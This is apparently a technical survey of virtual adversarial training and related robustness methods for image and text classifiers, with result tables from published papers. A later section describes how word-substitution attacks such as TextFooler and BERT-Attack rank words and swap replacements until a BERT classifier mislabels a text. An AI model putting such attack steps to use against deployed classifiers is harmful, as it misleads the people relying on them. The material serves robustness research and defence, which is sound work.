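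Perturbations of length 0.1 were almost invisible to people. At a length of about 1, the pictures were visibly corrupted but a person could still just about identify them, and Miyato and colleagues argue that a classifier should make no mistakes in this range. The VAT-trained network made far fewer errors there than the other network, whichever of the two the perturbations were made against. On MNIST, a VAT-trained network also resisted these perturbations better than an RPT-trained one, even when RPT averaged over nine random directions at each step. Training on the worst direction therefore gives some protection in that direction that training on random noise doesn't.

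For still larger perturbations, which ruined the pictures, the order reversed, and the ordinary network kept the original label more often than the VAT-trained network did. Miyato and colleagues call VAT's behaviour more natural, since there is no obvious reason to keep the original label for a picture that nobody can recognise.

The ordinary network's stable predictions may also mean that the search was weak. A larger ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one, so a thorough search of it does at least as much damage. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks lose nearly all their accuracy to thorough searches, even when the perturbations are so small that people barely notice them. If such a network keeps its label on a picture that a larger perturbation has ruined, the search probably missed perturbations that would have changed the label.

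The test also left out attackers who know the true label or take many steps, and other types of perturbation, such as rotation or blur. It didn't compare VAT with ordinary adversarial training, the obvious alternative defence.

### Why a one-step search can overstate robustness

Accuracy under attack counts an image as safe when the attack fails on it, but the attack can miss damaging perturbations in the ball around the image. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Training has a similar problem, because VAT computes its penalty at a single point in the ball around each input, and lowering the divergence there doesn't necessarily lower it elsewhere.

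A small example shows how the search can miss. Suppose a two-class model gives an input the score

$$z(r) = 2 - r_1 - 5r_2^2$$

under a perturbation $r=(r_1,r_2)$ of length at most 1, and predicts the first class when the score is positive. With no perturbation the score is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. At that point the score slopes only along $r_1$, so the Hessian of the divergence has a single non-zero eigenvalue and VAT's search returns $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$. The worse of these lowers the score to 1 and the probability to 0.73. The prediction survives, and the KL divergence is 0.07.

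The worst perturbation in the ball is about $(0.1, 0.995)$. It takes the score to $-3.05$ and the probability to 0.05. The resulting KL divergence is about 2.4, roughly 35 times the value that VAT penalises. More rounds of power iteration wouldn't help, because each round uses the curvature at the centre of the ball, and the large divergence appears only further out.

A search that takes several steps and recomputes the gradient after each one does find it. Starting from $(0, 0.05)$ with steps of length 0.25, and pulling any step that leaves the ball back into it, the search reaches a score of about $-2.6$ in five steps. Once $r_2$ is slightly above zero, the slope along $r_2$ grows with every step.

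A stronger search also lowers the measured robustness of real networks. Uesato and colleagues tested their best CIFAR-10 model with three attacks at the same $L_\infty$ radius of 8/255. Its accuracy was 63.65% under a 20-step gradient attack and 61.10% under 200 steps with 20 random restarts. The strongest attack, MultiTargeted, repeats that longer search once for each class it might push the prediction towards, and accuracy under it was 56.30%. More than seven points of the model's apparent robustness under the first attack were therefore due to that attack's weakness.

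Training can make this worse through gradient masking, where a network's gradients no longer help an attacker find damaging perturbations, although these still exist. Five published CIFAR-10 defences that masked gradients had between 0% and 15% accuracy against attacks that other researchers designed to get around the masking. No one has shown that VAT masks gradients, but a test that relies on VAT's own search couldn't rule it out.

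### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, arrived at nearly the same penalty by a different route. They started from the error under attack and looked for a quantity that bounds it and that gradient descent can minimise. Their method, TRADES, trains with

$$\min_\theta\;\; \ell(\mathcal D_l,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_x\;\max_{\|r\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(y\mid x,\theta)\,\big\|\,p(y\mid x+r,\theta)\,\big].$$

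The weight $\beta$, which the paper writes as $1/\lambda$, plays the same role as VAT's $\alpha$. Perturbations are bounded in the $L_\infty$ norm, and the update adjusts both distributions in the KL term, whereas VAT holds the first fixed.

The search is the more important difference. As in VAT, the gradient is zero at the unperturbed input, so TRADES similarly starts by adding a tiny amount of Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10 it then takes ten steps, compared with VAT's one. Each step moves every pixel value by 0.007 in the direction that raises the divergence, then brings it back within 0.031 (about 8/255) of its original value if necessary. Training with searches of this kind is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training, compared with up to three times for VAT.

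Increasing $\beta$ improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. The table shows Zhang, Xing and colleagues' results, in per cent, for a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10.

| Weight $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

A defender on CIFAR-10 would probably want a larger weight than the 1 that Miyato and colleagues used. On MNIST, robustness came with a much smaller loss of clean accuracy. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered accuracy on clean images by only a quarter of a percentage point.

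With a larger network and $\beta=6$, TRADES reached 56.61% accuracy under the 20-step attack and 56.43% under a 1,000-step attack. An earlier network trained by label-based adversarial training scored 47.04%, with slightly higher clean accuracy (87.30% against 84.92%). Part of that lead came from the training schedule, since the older method scored 52.93% when Uesato and colleagues retrained it with a shorter schedule like that of TRADES. TRADES still led under the MultiTargeted attack, by 52.58% to 47.10%. A label-free consistency term can therefore make a strong defence when combined with a thorough search and enough labelled data.

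The comparison also included a network trained for consistency under random Gaussian noise, which is close to RPT. Its accuracy was 94.64% on clean images and 0.15% under attack. Random noise can still help when it is also used at test time. Carmon and colleagues trained a network with much larger noise, then took the majority vote of its predictions on many noisy copies of each image. This guaranteed 63.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against every $L_\infty$ perturbation of up to 2/255. The guarantee applies only to the vote, and 2/255 is a quarter of the usual radius.

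The choice of attack also matters for TRADES. At the same radius, the larger network scored 81.58% against one older attack and 61.38% against another, but 56.61% against the 20-step attack. A weak attack can also make one defence look better than another. Uesato and colleagues trained a network of the same design with 100,000 extra unlabelled images, and it beat TRADES by 2.3 points under a 20-step attack but by 0.06 points under MultiTargeted.

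### VAT as a baseline under stronger attacks

Robustness requires more training data than clean accuracy does. Under attack, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 46% accuracy on test images but nearly 100% on its training images. Unlabelled images were a possible source of the extra data, and two teams tried using them in 2019, each comparing its method with a version of VAT.

Uesato and colleagues trained their networks on 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-10, or 1,000 labelled and 60,000 unlabelled images from SVHN. They adapted VAT to the $L_\infty$ ball by replacing power iteration with a single gradient step of size $\epsilon$. Their own method with "online targets" minimises the same KL penalty but searches for the perturbation in ten steps. The table gives percentage accuracy under a 20-step attack at radius 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for SVHN. Figures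 marked "about" are calculated from differences reported in the paper.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 32.5 | 66.0 |
| VAT, one-step search | about 39 | about 81 |
| Same penalty, ten-step search | about 45 | about 83 |
| Ten-step search, with fixed labels added | 54.1 | 84.4 |
| True labels for every image | 55.5 | 86.2 |

VAT's label-free penalty improves robustness here by about 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on SVHN. The better search adds another 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 but only 1.6 on SVHN, where the radius is much smaller. That fits the earlier example, since a local approximation tends to be more accurate in a small ball.

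The two searches differ in their objective as well as their number of steps. A search that maximises the KL divergence from a random starting point can end at a harmless perturbation, because if the random nudge makes the network more confident in its prediction, the divergence keeps growing as confidence rises. Uesato and colleagues instead searched for a perturbation that makes the network score another class above the one it currently predicts. This still needs no true label, and it avoids the problem VAT has with the perturbation's sign on confident predictions. Some of the gain may come from this change and not from the extra steps. All the scores in the table would probably be lower under the MultiTargeted attack.

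Carmon and colleagues ran a more favourable test of the penalty. They kept all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, added 500,000 unlabelled images from the web, and applied the KL penalty to both sets with a ten-step search. Their preferred method, robust self-training, trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses it to assign fixed labels to the rest, and then trains a new network on all the images with the TRADES loss. The attack used 40 steps and five restarts at radius 8/255. The last column is the difference between the first two.

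| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, labelled images only | 84.9 | 55.4 | 29.5 |
| VAT-style penalty on unlabelled images | 83.2 | 56.5 | 26.7 |
| Robust self-training | 89.7 | 62.5 | 27.2 |

With half a million extra images, the VAT-style penalty beat TRADES by only 1.1 points, though the TRADES network was slightly larger. Carmon and colleagues' own TRADES run on the smaller network reached 54.1%, which makes the gain 2.4 points, still far less than the gain from robust self-training.

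Robust self-training's advantage over the VAT-style penalty has little to do with stability. The attack lowered both methods' accuracy by about 27 points, and robust self-training lost slightly more. It finished six points ahead because it was 6.5 points more accurate before the attack. Carmon and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the training targets, which fits these numbers. The fixed labels came from an ordinary classifier that was 96% accurate on clean test images, so most of them were right. The VAT-style penalty takes its targets from the robust network itself, which never became that accurate, so those targets were less useful for training.

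The term that rewards confident predictions had helped VAT on clean images, but it reduced accuracy in this setting. On a smaller network, the VAT-style penalty alone gave 81.5% accuracy on clean images and 53.6% under attack. Adding the confidence term at a weight of 3 lowered these figures to 19.1% and 15.4%, and matching Miyato and colleagues' recipe would have required a weight of 6. Settings chosen for VAT as a regulariser can therefore work very badly when it is used as a defence.

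Later image defences have scored higher than these 2019 results, so the results are more useful for comparing methods tested side by side than for judging the best robustness now available.

### Stable but wrong

Since the penalty ignores the true labels, a network can satisfy it and still be wrong everywhere in the ball. Zhang, Xing and colleagues turn the earlier bound on the error under attack into an exact split, by counting a changed prediction only where the clean one was right:

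$$\text{error under attack} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The large TRADES network misclassified 43.4% of images under the 20-step attack. It misclassified 15.1% even without any perturbation. The other 28.3% is the boundary error, the share of images it classified correctly until the attack changed its prediction.

The TRADES paper also gives an example where the two parts conflict. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into intervals of width $\epsilon$ whose true labels alternate between negative and positive. A perfect classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, but every input lies within $\epsilon$ of a boundary, so an attacker can change every answer and raise the error to 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no perturbation changes its answer, so its error under attack stays at 50%. As $\beta$ grows, TRADES tends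 towards this useless classifier.

The example is deliberately extreme, because a permitted perturbation can change an input's true label. Researchers choose the radius for image tests so that this shouldn't happen. A picture of a frog still shows a frog after every pixel has changed by 8/255, so stability and correctness needn't conflict. In practice some conflict remains, as the falling clean accuracy in the TRADES results shows.

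The usual reply is that the labelled images teach the model the correct classes, and the penalty only has to extend them to the unlabelled images. On this view, a few labels should be enough for correctness, and the large amount of data that robustness requires can be unlabelled.

Image experiments provide good evidence for this. On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues raised accuracy under attack from 75.3% to 86.0% by adding 531,000 images without their labels. Using the true labels for the same images gave 86.4%, so the labels added less than half a point. When Uesato and colleagues gave half of the unlabelled CIFAR-10 images a random wrong class, accuracy under attack fell by less than ten points and stayed well above that from training on the labelled images alone. Uesato and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learns stability from these images, and that even a wrong label is of some use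 for this.

However, robustness can fall when there are too few true labels. On CIFAR-10, their best method scored 54.1% under attack with 4,000 true labels, 51.9% with 2,000 and 47.7% with 1,000.

Theory supports this in simple settings. Both teams studied a problem with two classes, each a round cloud of points in a high-dimensional space. A classifier needs many more examples there to be robust than to be merely accurate, and both teams proved that the additional examples can be unlabelled. In Uesato and colleagues' version, one labelled example is enough if the clouds aren't too spread out. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that robust self-training eliminates the tradeoff between clean and robust error in linear regression without noise. These proofs are for methods that label the extra data once, with a separate classifier, so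 they don't cover VAT, whose targets change as the network learns. The CIFAR-10 comparison suggests that this difference matters.

The reply also depends on the unlabelled images belonging to the classes being learned. Oliver and colleagues tested this for clean accuracy by training networks to classify six kinds of animal, with 400 labelled images of each. The unlabelled images came from four CIFAR-10 classes, and the researchers varied how many of those four were among the six animals. When the mismatch was large, adding the unlabelled images could make a network less accurate than using none. This affected all the semi-supervised methods they studied, including VAT, but they didn't retune the settings for the mismatched data and think that doing so might narrow the gap.

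The same thing can happen under attack. Uesato and colleagues collected web images and ranked them by how confidently a classifier assigned them to a CIFAR-10 class. With the top 200,000 images, their method reached 53.35% accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack. Extending the set to 500,000 added many more images from outside the CIFAR-10 classes, and accuracy under attack dropped to 48.99%, below the 52.58% that TRADES reached with no unlabelled images. Clean accuracy also fell, from 85.85% to 78.34%.

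Carmon and colleagues also took 500,000 images from the same web collection, and these improved robustness by a large amount. This may be because they had trained their filter to recognise pictures that belong to none of the ten classes. When they replaced half of the selected images with random ones from the collection, robustness still improved, but by less. In their two-cloud model, if only a fraction of the unlabelled points is relevant, the number of relevant points required grows in inverse proportion to that fraction. If one point in ten is relevant, this means ten times as many relevant points as when all are relevant, and therefore a hundred times as many unlabelled points in total.

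## How is it applied to text classifiers?

On text, VAT perturbs the vectors that represent words inside the model, because the words themselves can't change by small amounts. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) introduced this version in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* and cut a film-review classifier's error from 7.39% to 5.91%.

"Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification" proposes perturbing word vectors only as a regulariser. It describes the training strategy as "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because a perturbed vector doesn't match any word and an attacker presumably can't reach the layer of the network that holds the vectors.

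### From words to vectors

A text classifier receives each word as an entry in a fixed vocabulary, usually written as a one-hot vector. This is a list with one place for every word in the vocabulary. It has a 1 in the place of the word it represents and 0 everywhere else. If the vocabulary were "bad", "film" and "good", then "good" would be (0, 0, 1). A small perturbation might turn this into (0.02, −0.01, 0.99), which doesn't represent any word. The words nearest to "good" are "bad" and "film", both at a distance of 1.41.

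The network's first layer replaces each one-hot vector with an embedding, whose numbers can change by any amount. Miyato and colleagues join the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector $s$ and run VAT's search on $s$, as they would on the pixels of an image. Their IMDB film reviews averaged 239 words, and each embedding has 256 numbers, so a typical $s$ has about 61,000 numbers. The radius $\epsilon$ limits the length of the whole perturbation, so the search can concentrate most of the perturbation on a few influential words.

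The classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a memory of the earlier words. Before it was trained to classify, it was trained to predict the next word in both labelled and unlabelled texts.

### How the model could cheat

Unlike the pixels of an image, embeddings are parameters that training adjusts, so the model can lower the penalty without becoming any smoother. Suppose training multiplies every embedding by 100 and divides the weights applied to them by 100. The outputs on clean text stay the same, but a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ now has a hundredth of its former effect inside the network. For small perturbations, the penalty grows with the square of that effect, so it falls to about a ten-thousandth of its former value.

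Miyato and colleagues prevent this by normalising the embeddings before perturbing them:

$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}},\qquad \mathrm{E}(v)=\sum_j f_j v_j,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(v)=\sum_j f_j\,\big(v_j-\mathrm{E}(v)\big)^2.$$

Here $v_k$ is the embedding of word $k$, and $f_j$ is the frequency of word $j$ in the training texts. The formula applies separately to each of the embedding's 256 components. Multiplying every embedding by 100 also multiplies the square root of the variance by 100, so the normalised vectors stay the same and the larger embeddings do not reduce the perturbation's effect.

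The protection is weaker for rare words because they have little influence on the variance. If a word makes up one ten-thousandth of the text, its normalised values can in principle still reach 100. Normalisation alone did not improve accuracy on IMDB, where the baseline had an error of 7.33% without it and 7.39% with it.

### The loss over labelled and unlabelled texts

With $N$ labelled texts, and $N'$ texts in total, the model minimises

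$$-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n\mid s_n,\theta)\;+\;\frac1{N'}\sum_{n'=1}^{N'}\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\cdot\mid s_{n'},\hat\theta)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid s_{n'}+r_{n'},\theta)\,\big].$$

The first sum is the ordinary loss over the labelled texts only, and the second is VAT's penalty over all the texts. The search for each $r_{n'}$ uses one round of power iteration, as for images.

The IMDB dataset contains 25,000 labelled reviews for training, 50,000 unlabelled ones and another 25,000 for testing. The table gives the test errors. Every method, including the baseline, used the pretrained network and randomly dropped parts of the embeddings during training.

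| Training | Test error (%) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.39 |
| Random noise, labelled reviews | 7.20 |
| Random noise, all reviews | 6.78 |
| Adversarial training, labelled reviews | 6.21 |
| VAT, all reviews | 5.91 |
| Adversarial training and VAT together | 6.09 |

Adding random noise to all the reviews achieved about two-fifths of VAT's improvement, so more than half of that improvement came from the choice of the perturbation's direction. The difference was larger when only the labelled reviews were perturbed, with random noise lowering the error by 0.19 percentage points and adversarial training by 1.18. Because adversarial training used only the labelled reviews, it eventually overfitted even the task of resisting perturbations, whereas VAT's penalty on the test reviews stayed low throughout training.

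The training also changed which words the model treated as similar. In the baseline, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good". Pretraining tends to put such words close together because they can describe the same nouns. After VAT, "bad" was only the 21st-nearest neighbour. Its cosine distance from "good" (one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors) grew from 0.361 to 0.464, whereas random noise raised the distance only to 0.377. Miyato and colleagues explain that the penalty separates these words because it stops a small change in the vectors from reversing the meaning of a sentence.

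VAT also lowered the error on electronics reviews (from 6.24% to 5.54%), news topics (7.40% to 7.05%) and Wikipedia categories (0.90% to 0.76%). On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film-review snippets averaging 20 words, it raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. There were fewer than 10,000 labelled snippets and almost eight million unlabelled texts. The researchers suspect that the penalty overwhelmed the labelled loss, which made the model stable but less accurate. Adding adversarial training on the labelled snippets lowered the error to 16.6%.

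### How far the perturbations reach

The sizes of the vectors support the first reason for not calling this a defence. After normalisation, each of a word's 256 numbers has a variance of 1 across the training texts, so a typical word vector has a length of about 16. If "good" and "bad" both have this length, their cosine distance in the baseline means they are about 13.6 apart. A radius of 5, which worked very well on IMDB, limits the combined perturbation of all the words in a review. Even if the whole perturbation were applied to "good", it would move the vector only slightly more than a third of the way to "bad". Spread evenly over 239 words, it would move each by about 0.3.

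Zhu and colleagues, whose method FreeLB also perturbs embeddings, argue by contrast that an attacker who can alter embeddings is strictly stronger than one who can only alter text, because many changes to the embeddings correspond to no possible text. If so, resisting the first attacker should be enough to resist the second, provided the ball is large enough to contain the second attacker's word changes. Replacing "good" with "bad" moves the embedding by 13.6, well outside a ball of radius 5.

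Virtual adversarial training (VAT) trains a text classifier on small perturbations to its word embeddings. An attacker without access to the embedding layer can't make these perturbations, but can still make large ones by typing different words. Smoothing the model near the original text may also help against these larger changes, but testing this requires attacks that change actual words.

Distance in embedding space is also a poor measure of meaning. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) makes this point about text features in general, but still uses small feature perturbations as one way to train its detector. Perturbing features is convenient because it avoids a search through possible rewordings. The paper compares this approach with training on texts that a language model has rephrased.

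### Perturbations that point towards words

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, kept VAT's penalty but allowed perturbations only in directions that lead to other words. For the word in position $t$, the perturbation is

$$r^{(t)}=\sum_{k}\alpha_k^{(t)}\,d_k^{(t)},$$

where $d_k^{(t)}$ is a vector of length 1 pointing from that word towards word $k$, and the sum covers its ten nearest neighbours. The search finds the weights $\alpha$ that most increase the KL divergence. The largest weight then indicates the replacement that the perturbation most resembles.

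The researchers expected this restriction to reduce accuracy, but it mostly didn't. The error on IMDB was 5.66%, compared with 5.69% for their own run of ordinary VAT, and it was also slightly lower on three of the other four text-classification datasets. Perturbing towards randomly picked neighbours gave an error of 6.08%, compared with 6.44% for random noise, so directions towards real words seem to be useful even when picked at random. Their run of ordinary VAT also did well on Rotten Tomatoes, with an error of 14.26% against a baseline of 17.36%, so the earlier failure on that dataset probably came from the training set-up.

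Sato and colleagues' examples of readable perturbations come from a version of the method that uses true labels. In one positive review, the perturbation pointed from "better" to "worse". For the same review, the unrestricted perturbation best matched replacing the end-of-text marker with "Analyze". Sato and colleagues also made some of the suggested replacements to produce real texts. Changing "this" to "that" in a negative review made the classifier label it positive.

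The method makes perturbations easier to interpret, but training still uses points between words, and the researchers replace words only afterwards. A perturbation that points towards a real word may also change the meaning. If "worse" replaced "better", for example, a model that gave the same answer would often be wrong.

### Consistency penalties in pretrained transformers

From 2019, researchers applied these methods to transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa. These models first learn general patterns of language by filling in hidden words in a large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains them on a particular task, often with only a few thousand labelled examples, so overfitting is again a problem.

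The table compares the main methods. A token is a word or part of a word, and the $L_2$ limits apply to all the embeddings of a text joined together.

| Method | Uses true labels to find the perturbation | Search steps | Limit on the perturbation | Loss on the perturbed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAT on text | No | 1 | $L_2$, with normalised embeddings | KL divergence from the model's clean output |
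| SMART | No | 1 | $L_\infty$, 0.00001 | KL divergence in both directions |
| ALUM | No | 1 | $L_\infty$, 0.00001 | Loss against the model's clean output |
| FreeLB | Yes | 2–3 | $L_2$ | Task loss against the true label |
| TA-VAT | Yes | 2–3 | $L_2$, with further limits per token | Task loss against the true label |

*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) adds a label-free consistency penalty to the ordinary task loss. For classification, this penalty is the symmetric sum $\mathrm{KL}[p\|q]+\mathrm{KL}[q\|p]$, where $p$ and $q$ are the model's outputs for the clean and perturbed embeddings. For tasks where the model predicts a number, it is the squared difference between the two outputs. A second term keeps the model's outputs close to those produced by a running average of its past parameters.

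SMART raised BERT's accuracy from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI, a dataset with 393,000 training pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Without the consistency penalty, accuracy was 84.8%, so the penalty accounted for most of the gain. On RTE, a similar task with 2,500 pairs, SMART raised accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%. Removing the penalty lowered it to 70.8%, a difference of one example in the 277-example development set, and removing SMART's other term made no difference. Since either term alone achieved nearly the whole gain, it is hard to credit the improvement on RTE to the consistency penalty in particular.

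SMART's perturbations are extremely small. RoBERTa-large represents each token with 1,024 numbers, so a text of 100 tokens has 102,400 numbers. Changing every one by 0.00001 gives a perturbation with an $L_2$ length of 0.0032. FreeLB's radii on eight GLUE tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.6, about 50 to 190 times as long. SMART's better scores are therefore weak evidence that it protects classifiers against replaced words.

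ALUM extends the label-free penalty to pretraining, where the model's output is a set of probabilities for the hidden word. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* reports that pretraining benefits from a heavier penalty than fine-tuning, with a weight of 10 rather than 1. In the main experiment, BERT trained normally for 500,000 steps and then with the penalty for another 500,000. Each step with the penalty took about 1.5 times as long as a normal step, so the fair comparison is with a BERT model trained normally for more steps. ALUM scored 85.8% on MNLI, compared with 85.0% for that model.

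The same comparison included Adversarial SQuAD, a question-answering test in which each passage contains an added, distracting sentence. ALUM had an F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, of 60.4, against 56.2 for the model with extra training. On the ordinary version of the test, ALUM led by only 1.2 points. Its larger lead with the distracting sentences suggests some benefit beyond tiny perturbations, but both models still scored about 30 points lower with those sentences than without them.

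### Is the worst direction still necessary?

In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (2020), Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues replaced SMART's search with random noise and kept the two-way KL penalty. Their method, R3F, is much like RPT applied to embeddings. It matched or beat SMART and FreeLB on many GLUE tasks, and in direct comparisons on three tasks, its median and best scores over ten runs were higher than SMART's. The researchers estimate that an R3F training step takes four times as much computation as one forward pass, compared with three times for ordinary fine-tuning and at least six for SMART or FreeLB.

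This conflicts with the IMDB experiment, where worst-case perturbations clearly beat noise. The small radius may partly explain the difference, since the two penalties can differ in little but scale when perturbations are tiny. Pretraining may also matter, since BERT and RoBERTa start from much better representations than the LSTM did. R3F's scores are for ordinary test texts. They give reason to doubt that regularisation needs a worst-case search, but not necessarily that a defence does, since an attacker looks for the worst change.

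### FreeLB and TA-VAT

FreeLB starts each search from a random perturbation and takes two or three gradient steps. Each step also yields a gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these parameter gradients and updates the parameters once, so the model learns from several perturbed copies of each text. It has no separate loss on the clean text. With BERT-base, it raised the overall GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4.

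Zhu and colleagues also measured resistance to perturbations in embedding space, using a 2,000-step search for the perturbation that most raises the loss. They included only sentences that all the models classified correctly. On CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the median increase in loss was 0.00061 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.00014 after FreeLB. This is good evidence of greater stability inside the ball, but the perturbed inputs did not have to correspond to real sentences.

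FreeLB leaves out the normalisation step. *DeBERTa* (2020) restores it in a variant of VAT for large transformers, because word vectors vary in length, and this variation grows with model size and makes training unstable. The paper reports that normalising the vectors before perturbing them substantially improved results, especially in larger models.

TA-VAT builds on FreeLB by treating tokens individually. Li and Qiu argue that the same word carries similar information in different texts, so a perturbation found for it in one text is a useful starting point in the next. They also argue that some words matter more than others and should be allowed larger perturbations.

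1. Create a table that stores one small random perturbation for every token in the vocabulary.
2. For each batch of texts, look up the stored perturbation of every token. Add a second, freshly drawn perturbation that covers the whole text.
3. Run the model on the perturbed embeddings and compute the loss against the true label. Backpropagate to get gradients for both kinds of perturbation and for the parameters.
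4. Move each token's perturbation a fixed distance along its own gradient. Then multiply it by the ratio of its previous length to that of the longest token perturbation in the text, so that tokens with small perturbations stay more tightly limited. If all the token perturbations together exceed the radius $\epsilon$, shrink them to fit.
5. Move the whole-text perturbation along its gradient too, with only the overall limit $\epsilon$.
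6. After repeating steps 3 to 5 for the chosen number of rounds, save the token perturbations in the table. Update the model with the average of the parameter gradients.

The stored perturbations and the token limits each improved BERT's score on RTE's development set. BERT scored 63.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 70.0% with adversarial training that used neither addition. Adding stored perturbations alone raised the score to 72.5%, adding token limits alone raised it to 73.0%, and adding both raised it to 74.0%.

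The paper's abstract reports that TA-VAT raised BERT's GLUE score from 78.3 to 80.9, but the size of this gain is uncertain. The body of the paper gives the starting score as 79.3. The 78.3 figure also includes a ninth task missing from the paper's table of test results. Averaged over the eight tasks in that table, BERT scores 80.0, FreeLB 81.2 and TA-VAT 81.5. TA-VAT therefore gains about 1.5 points over BERT and slightly less than 0.4 over FreeLB.

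The original version of VAT is still used to learn from few labels. *USB* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) includes it among 14 semi-supervised methods run with BERT on five text datasets, in some cases with only ten labelled examples per class. VAT has also become a baseline defence, despite the original warning. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), a study of how to protect detectors of machine-generated text from attack, lists VAT and TA-VAT as separate adversarial training methods.

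## Does it protect text classifiers against changed words and letters?

In published tests, TA-VAT, which uses true labels to choose its perturbations, gave partial protection that varied widely between datasets. On IMDB film reviews, it raised BERT's accuracy under a word-swapping attack from 10.3% to 28.2%. On SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, it raised accuracy only from 6.6% to 10.7%. A brief search found no test of label-free VAT under the same attacks, so the case for VAT itself rests mostly on its similarity to TA-VAT.

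### How the attacks work

TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack are programs that edit a text to make a classifier mislabel it. They first estimate how much each word matters to the prediction, typically by deleting or hiding the word and measuring how far the probability of the correct class falls. They then try several replacements for each word, starting with the most important, and keep the one that lowers that probability most. The attack ends when the predicted class changes, or when the program runs out of words to try or reaches its query limit.

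The three attacks differ mainly in the replacements they try. TextFooler picks words whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the original word's, which is a rough test for synonyms. BERT-Attack hides the word and uses BERT's predictions to fill the gap, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversarial GLUE*. TextBugger mixes word swaps with letter changes, according to *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024), so it might turn "terrible" into "terrib1e".

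TextFooler attacks a model using only its outputs, not its parameters. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced it, reports that it brought almost every model tested below 10% accuracy while changing less than a fifth of the words. Such edits can look harmless. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) gives the example of a film review that a classifier rated positive with 71% confidence. Five small changes, including "belated" to "overdue" and "congratulations" to "felicitations", made the rating narrowly negative.

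### How researchers score them

The main score is accuracy under attack. Researchers also report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked texts whose prediction the attack changes, and the average number of queries the attack makes per text. Suppose a classifier gets 936 of 1,000 news items right, and TextFooler changes its answer on 745 of those. The success rate is 745/936, or 79.6%, and accuracy under attack is 191/1,000, or 19.1%. An undefended BERT got these scores in the 2021 benchmark described below, where TextFooler made an average of 317 queries per text.

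As with images, a weak search can make accuracy under attack look too high. For text, it can also look too low, because a replacement may change the meaning, and a classifier that then changes its answer isn't making a mistake. Wang, Xu and colleagues had five people label each machine-made adversarial example. At least four of the five agreed on the original label for only about 10% of the examples. Part of the apparent drop in accuracy under these attacks may therefore come from texts that no longer deserve their original label.

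### The 2021 benchmark

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared eleven defences on BERT, one of them their own. Earlier papers had each chosen their own attack settings, so their results couldn't settle which defence was best. Li and colleagues gave every attack the same limits:

- The edited text had to have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, as measured by a separate sentence-comparison model.
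- The attack could consider at most 50 replacements for any word.
- It could change at most 30% of the words on AG News, a set of short news items, and 10% on IMDB.
- It could query the model at most 50 times for each word in the text.

AG News texts average 44 words and IMDB reviews 208, so these limits allow about 13 changed words in an average news text and 21 in an average review. The researchers measured clean accuracy on the full test sets and accuracy under attack on 1,000 randomly chosen texts. The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent, for some of the defences.

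| Defence | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: TextBugger | AG News: BERT-Attack | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: TextBugger | IMDB: BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| PGD | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| TA-VAT | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
| Training on adversarial texts | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
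| FreeLB++ | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

PGD is ordinary embedding-space adversarial training with several gradient steps. FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' version of FreeLB, with more steps and no limit on the radius.

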